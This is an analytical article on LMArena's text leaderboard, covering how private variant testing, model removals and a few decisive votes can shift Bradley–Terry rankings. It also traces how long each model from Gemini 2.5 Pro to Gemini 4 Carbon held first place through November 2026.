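Removing models from the leaderboard can distort the scores of those that remain. The Bradley–Terry model estimates how two models compare from their results against shared opponents, which works only if those results still apply. Singh and colleagues simulated four models while the prompts shifted from one kind of task to another. Removing one model halfway through changed the ranking of the others. They chose the win rates, so the simulation shows that removals can change the order, but not whether they did so at the top of the real leaderboard.

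Removing the leading model ends its time in first place immediately, as happened to the first GPT-4 in 2023. In its reply, LMArena did not dispute the number of removals, and it promised to explain more clearly how it retires models and to mark the retired ones.

### Was private testing open to everyone?

Singh and colleagues called private testing an "unstated policy" for preferred companies. LMArena pointed out that its policy had been public since 1 March 2024 and that any company could submit as many variants as the site had capacity for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

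Each side is partly right about whether LMArena had disclosed private testing. Its 2024 policy described anonymous tests with private results. But LMArena promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that companies may test several variants, which suggests that the existing version did not. A smaller laboratory could have read the 2024 policy without realising that a rival might test 27 variants. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories.

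They also asked LMArena to publish the score of every variant and to limit each company to a fixed number, such as three at a time. LMArena, however, sees private tests as feedback during development and publishes scores only for models that people can use. Arena (2026) kept this approach in its policy of 30 April 2026, which lets companies test multiple variants and receive the results privately. A test normally runs until the model has at least 1,000 votes.

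### The "preliminary" tag

LMArena made one change aimed at selection. Previously, it published a privately tested model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, counting from the start of the test. In its reply to the paper, it promised to mark such scores "provisional" until the model received 2,000 new votes after release, but only if more than ten models had been tested in parallel.

The version Arena introduced on 18 September 2025 has a different name and covers more models. Any model tested anonymously before its release has a "preliminary" score until it collects enough new votes.

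The preliminary tag marks scores that may still include a gain from luck, which disappears with more votes. A model with a preliminary score can still take first place and end another model's tenure. The tag also doesn't correct for the advantage of choosing the variant that voters like best, or show how many variants the company tested or what they scored. A cautious count of tenures could recognise a new leader only after the tag is removed. This would exclude some brief leads but would also date genuine ones too late.

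### How few votes decide first place

Even without private testing, a small number of votes can decide which model is first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every combination would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores. The recalculation is exact, so every change they report is real, but the method may miss smaller sets.

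In a public dataset of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two votes (0.003% of the total) was enough to replace GPT-4-0125-preview with GPT-4-1106-preview in first place. Removing three changed the top five.

Both decisive votes were defeats of GPT-4-1106-preview by much weaker models, Vicuna-13B (ranked 43rd) and StripedHyena-Nous-7B (45th). Such upsets affect scores more than ordinary defeats because the Bradley–Terry model gives more weight to surprising results. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score almost twice as much as a loss in an even match.

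Other leaderboards were less sensitive, though most of them only slightly:

| Dataset | Votes or games removed | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench did better because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions. It also included only six models.

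The two votes were the ones whose removal would affect the ranking most, and removing two at random would almost never have this effect. The result mainly shows that the two models were nearly tied, as their confidence intervals would already suggest. But ranking models by those intervals doesn't entirely solve the problem. Huang and colleagues also found leaderboards where a model was the sole leader under that method until they removed a small share of the votes.

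Under a strict count, a few votes can therefore change which model is first and when its time in first place begins or ends. Dishonest votes could do the same, and since 17 September 2025 Arena has excluded users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous. Counting by company instead of by model would have avoided the problem in the Chatbot Arena example, because both GPT-4 models belonged to OpenAI.

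## Leaders from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4, and whether tenure is still falling

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took first place around 25 March 2025 and held it for about 135 days, until August. No model had led for that long since GPT-4, whose run lasted 321 days. In 2026 two Anthropic models led for months at a time. Average tenure fell sharply after GPT-4 but has since risen.

Most dates in the table below come from Arena's changelog. It records when a model joined the text board but not its rank, so these dates are right only if each leader went straight to first place. The fifth column ignores other versions of the same model.

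| First from | Model | Company | Score | Lead over next model | Days held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, several versions | Google | 1480 (June) | 53 | about 135 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | – | – | at most 71 |
| By 17 October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro again | Google | 1451 | 5 | 31 or more |
| 17 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 | xAI | – | – | 1 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | – | – | 80 |
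| 6 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1505 | 19 | 124 to 149 |
| 10 June to 5 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 1509 (August) | 4 | 82 to 107 |
| 25 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1509 | – | 5 |
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 1525 | 16 | 40 to 46 |
| 9 to 15 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1527 | 7 | 14 or more |

### From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro

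Gemini 2.5 Pro's first run lasted partly because Google released improved versions under the same name in May and June. On 22 June 2025, in Cherry AI's copy of the board, Google held the top two places with scores of 1480 and 1446, and OpenAI's best model had 1427. With a 53-point lead, Google's top model would be expected to win about 58% of battles against OpenAI's. The June version led for at most 63 days before GPT-5 arrived, so the run looks much less exceptional if each version is counted separately.

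GPT-5 debuted in first place on 7 August, but by 17 October, according to LMArena's snapshot, Gemini 2.5 Pro was back on top and gpt-5-high was 14 points behind. Google had not released a new Gemini 2.5 Pro in the meantime, so GPT-5 lost the lead to an older model, as o1-preview had a year earlier. Another model may have led briefly in between, since Claude Opus 4.1 was only five points behind in October.

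Grok 4.1 led for one day before Gemini 3 Pro joined the leaderboard and took first place. Claude Opus 4.5 joined eight days later and was still 15 points behind Gemini 3 Pro in February.

### Anthropic's eight months in first place

Claude Opus 4.6 took first place from Gemini 3 Pro in February 2026 and still held it in late March. It probably stayed first until Claude Fable 5 replaced it, although Claude Opus 4.7, which joined the leaderboard in April and scored almost the same, could have led for a few days.

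Arena added Fable 5 on 10 June, but the model may have taken some weeks to reach first place. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly copy of the rankings on a Chinese technology site, lists it at 1505 in the week of 6–12 July, one point above Opus 4.6. Fable 5 was also first the week before, so it had taken the lead by 5 July. On 12 July Arena discarded all of Fable 5's votes from before 1 July on four boards, not including the text board.

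Fable 5's lead was never secure. It was four points at the start of August and two in early September, when IT之家 listed Fable 5 at 1507 ±5 and Opus 4.6 at 1505 ±4. Under the lenient count, Opus 4.6 probably shared first place for 236 days, from February until Gemini 4 Argon arrived on 30 September. Anthropic led for the same 236 days, longer than any company since OpenAI's run with GPT-4.

### Three changes in the autumn of 2026

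Claude Opus 5.5 joined the text board on 25 September and lost first place to Argon five days later. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) gives slightly later dates for both models, four days apart. Its scores, 1525 for Argon and 1509 for Claude Opus 5.5, make Argon's lead the clearest at the top since February.

Sources disagree about when Gemini 4 Carbon passed Argon. 杨 gives 29 October, which would end Argon's run after 29 days, but that date is close to Carbon's launch. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) announced the model on 28 October, when Google was offering it only to selected users. Constantin's *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (2026) also described a restricted release. IT之家 puts Carbon's Arena debut in the week of 9–15 November, with 1526 points to Argon's 1522. The November date is more likely because it refers to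 the leaderboard itself, and it would make Argon's run 40 to 46 days.

A week later, IT之家 reported Carbon at 1527 ±10 and Argon at 1520 ±5, a statistical tie. Carbon's vote count went from 4,273 to 4,262 that week, while Argon gained 6,414 votes. The Arena had apparently stopped, or nearly stopped, entering Carbon in battles. If that continues, voters will have little chance to correct Carbon's score, and its lead will depend mostly on how other models do.

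### Average tenure fell, then rose

Under a strict count, one leader follows another without a gap, so the mean tenure is the length of the period divided by the number of leaders. Errors in the handover dates don't affect it. For example, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 led for a combined 231 days whether Fable 5 took over on 10 June or 5 July.

| Period | Days | Completed leads | Mean days per lead |
|---|---|---|---|
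| May 2023 to March 2024 | 321 | 1 | 321 |
| March 2024 to March 2025 | 364 | 14 | 26 |
| March to November 2025 | 238 | 4 | 60 |
| November 2025 to November 2026 | 356 to 362 | 5 | 71 to 72 |

The median also rose, from about three weeks in the second period to 80 days in the last. The last period has only five leads, so its exact average means little. Starting it one day earlier would add Grok 4.1's one-day lead and lower both the mean and the median to about 60 days.

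Part of the rise comes from how the leaders are counted. The 14 leads of 2024–25 include several dated versions of ChatGPT-4o-latest, whereas all the versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro count as one. Counting its three versions separately lowers the mean for March to November 2025 from 60 days to 40, which is still well above 26. Counting GPT-4's versions separately also reduces its tenure from 321 days to between 80 and 107 per version. Tenure by version therefore fell much less after GPT-4 than the table suggests, but it still fell and then recovered. The company changed its scoring in mid-2025, so the periods before and after are not strictly comparable.

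First place has also moved between companies less often. It changed hands nine times in the year to 25 March 2025, about once every 40 days, and six times in the following 20 months, about once every 100 days. Two of those six changes were Grok 4.1 taking the lead and then losing it.

### The 35-day average

In January 2026 Smith reported a much shorter figure on the site Aigazine. According to Smith, LMArena had analysed every leader since mid-2023 and found that the average top model now keeps first place for about 35 days. Smith was reporting the analysis second-hand and didn't specify whether the average is a mean or a median.

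If 35 days is a mean for the whole period, there were about 28 leaders in the roughly 977 days between GPT-4's arrival in May 2023 and mid-January 2026. This section and the earlier table list only 20, which gives a mean of 49 days. An analysis with access to every update might find eight more, especially if it counted each version of GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro separately.

Leaving out GPT-4 gives a closer match. From Claude 3 Opus onward, there were 19 leaders in about 656 days, an average of 35 days each. The match could be a coincidence, but leaving out GPT-4 would fit Smith's wording, which contrasts recent leaders with GPT-4. Either way, an average over such a long period can't show that tenure was still falling at the end of it.

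Smith also reported that most former leaders leave the top five within five months and the top ten after about seven. Opus 4.6 has lasted longer. Seven months after joining the board it was second, and after more than nine months it was eighth.

BenchLM, a site that compares AI models, counts 21 changes of leader and a longest tenure of five months. Its monthly snapshots make tenures look longer because they miss brief leads like Grok 4.1's unless a snapshot falls on the right day. Its data also lack GPT-4's early months, and therefore the longest lead of all, which makes tenures look shorter.

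Carbon was still first in IT之家's table for 23–29 November, after 14 to 20 days in the lead. Counting this unfinished tenure as complete would cut the average for the past year from about 71 days to 63, even though Carbon could lead for months. The January figure had the same problem if it included Gemini 3 Pro, which was then the leader. Gemini 3 Pro had led for about 54 days at that point and eventually reached 80.

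### Tenure on a benchmark index

Tenure at the top differs when models are ranked by test scores instead of votes. In July, the research organisation Epoch AI used *The Epoch Brief* (2026) to announce an analysis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score per model. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus appeared on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks.

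The mean is almost the same, at 49 days. Sixteen models completed their leads in the 784 days from Claude 3 Opus to the release of GPT-5.5 Pro, which was the leader when Epoch AI published the analysis.

The longest leads on the index after GPT-4's were consecutive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led for 84 days from June 2024, then o1-mini for 96 and o1 for 98. After o1's lead ended in March 2025, no completed lead lasted longer than GPT-5's 61 days. The longest leads on the index therefore became shorter while leads on the Arena became longer.

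Differences in method explain some of this. Epoch AI measures from one release date to the next and uses current scores, so a leader cannot lose first place to an older model, as GPT-5 did on the Arena. It also counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader, and notes that several leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted. A small difference can also extend a lead. Fable 5 scored 161.00 when it came out in June 2026, just below GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.29, so GPT-5.5 Pro stayed first.

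The two rankings also measure different things. In late 2024 OpenAI and Google repeatedly took first place on the Arena with updated chat models, while o1-mini led the index from September to December. In 2026, by contrast, benchmark scores kept rising while Arena voters still liked Opus 4.6 about as much as any newer model.

### The text leader need not lead elsewhere

The Arena's rankings had diverged by November 2026. IT之家 published the scores below for three of its boards on 23 November. The agent board ranks models by signals from real tasks, such as whether users download the resulting files or have to correct the model, and its main score is a percentage. Some models ran at different reasoning settings on different boards.

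| Model | Text | Web development | Agent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1st (1527) | 4th (1769) | – |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3rd (1513) | 6th (1765) | 3rd (18.3%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5th (1506) | 2nd (1819) | 2nd (19.1%) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 7th (1503) | 1st (1824) | 1st (27.4%) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | not in top ten | 5th (1766) | 7th (13.9%) |

Fable 5.2 trailed Carbon by 24 points on text and led it by 55 on web development. OpenAI had four of the top ten models for web development and none of the top ten on text.

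Fable 5.2 had also overtaken Carbon on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, another combined benchmark score. Carbon took first place there when it launched on 28 October. By 30 November Fable 5.2 was first, according to 中华网's *DeepSeek何以领跑OpenRouter用量榜 调用量创纪录* (2026). Carbon therefore led the index for at most 33 days.

### Why some leads last days and others months

Release dates account for the shortest leads. Grok 4.1 and Opus 5.5 each reached first place just before Google released a stronger model. Opus 5.5 scored about as well as Fable 5, which had led for roughly three months, so its lead lasted only five days more because of Google's release schedule than because of its own quality. A company can also end its own model's lead early, as Google did when Carbon replaced Argon.

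The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that competition has become fiercer since GPT-4, with smaller improvements that come faster. This fits the Arena in 2024, when OpenAI and Google took the lead from each other within days. It fits 2026 less well, because Anthropic had led for most of the year by late November, when only Google, Meta and Anthropic had models in the text board's top ten.

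Smaller improvements can shorten or lengthen tenure. When scores are close, even a slightly better model can take first place, which shortens the leader's tenure. But a new model may also fail to beat the leader, which lengthens it. Anthropic released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 after Opus 4.6, and none had a higher text score than Opus 4.6 in the summer tables.

These newer models were often better at other work. At the start of August, IT之家 reported that Opus 5 ranked seventh on the text board, 13 points below Opus 4.6, but first on the web development board. The web development lead changed quickly. IT之家 had reported Moonshot's Kimi K3 in first place in mid-July. Opus 5 had passed it by 2 August, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led by 6 September. Fable 5 led the text board in each of those weeks.

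Between 2 August and 22 November, the top web development score rose 119 points, from 1705 to 1824, while the top text score rose 18. The web development scale seems to have been stable, since the score of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max on it changed by only two points.

The most likely reason for the long leads of 2026 is therefore that companies were concentrating on coding and agent work, where improvements help less in ordinary chat. Alternatively, the newer models may have improved at chat, but voters could no longer tell because the older ones already answered most everyday questions well. The scores fit both explanations, and under either one a long lead on the text board doesn't mean that AI progress has slowed.
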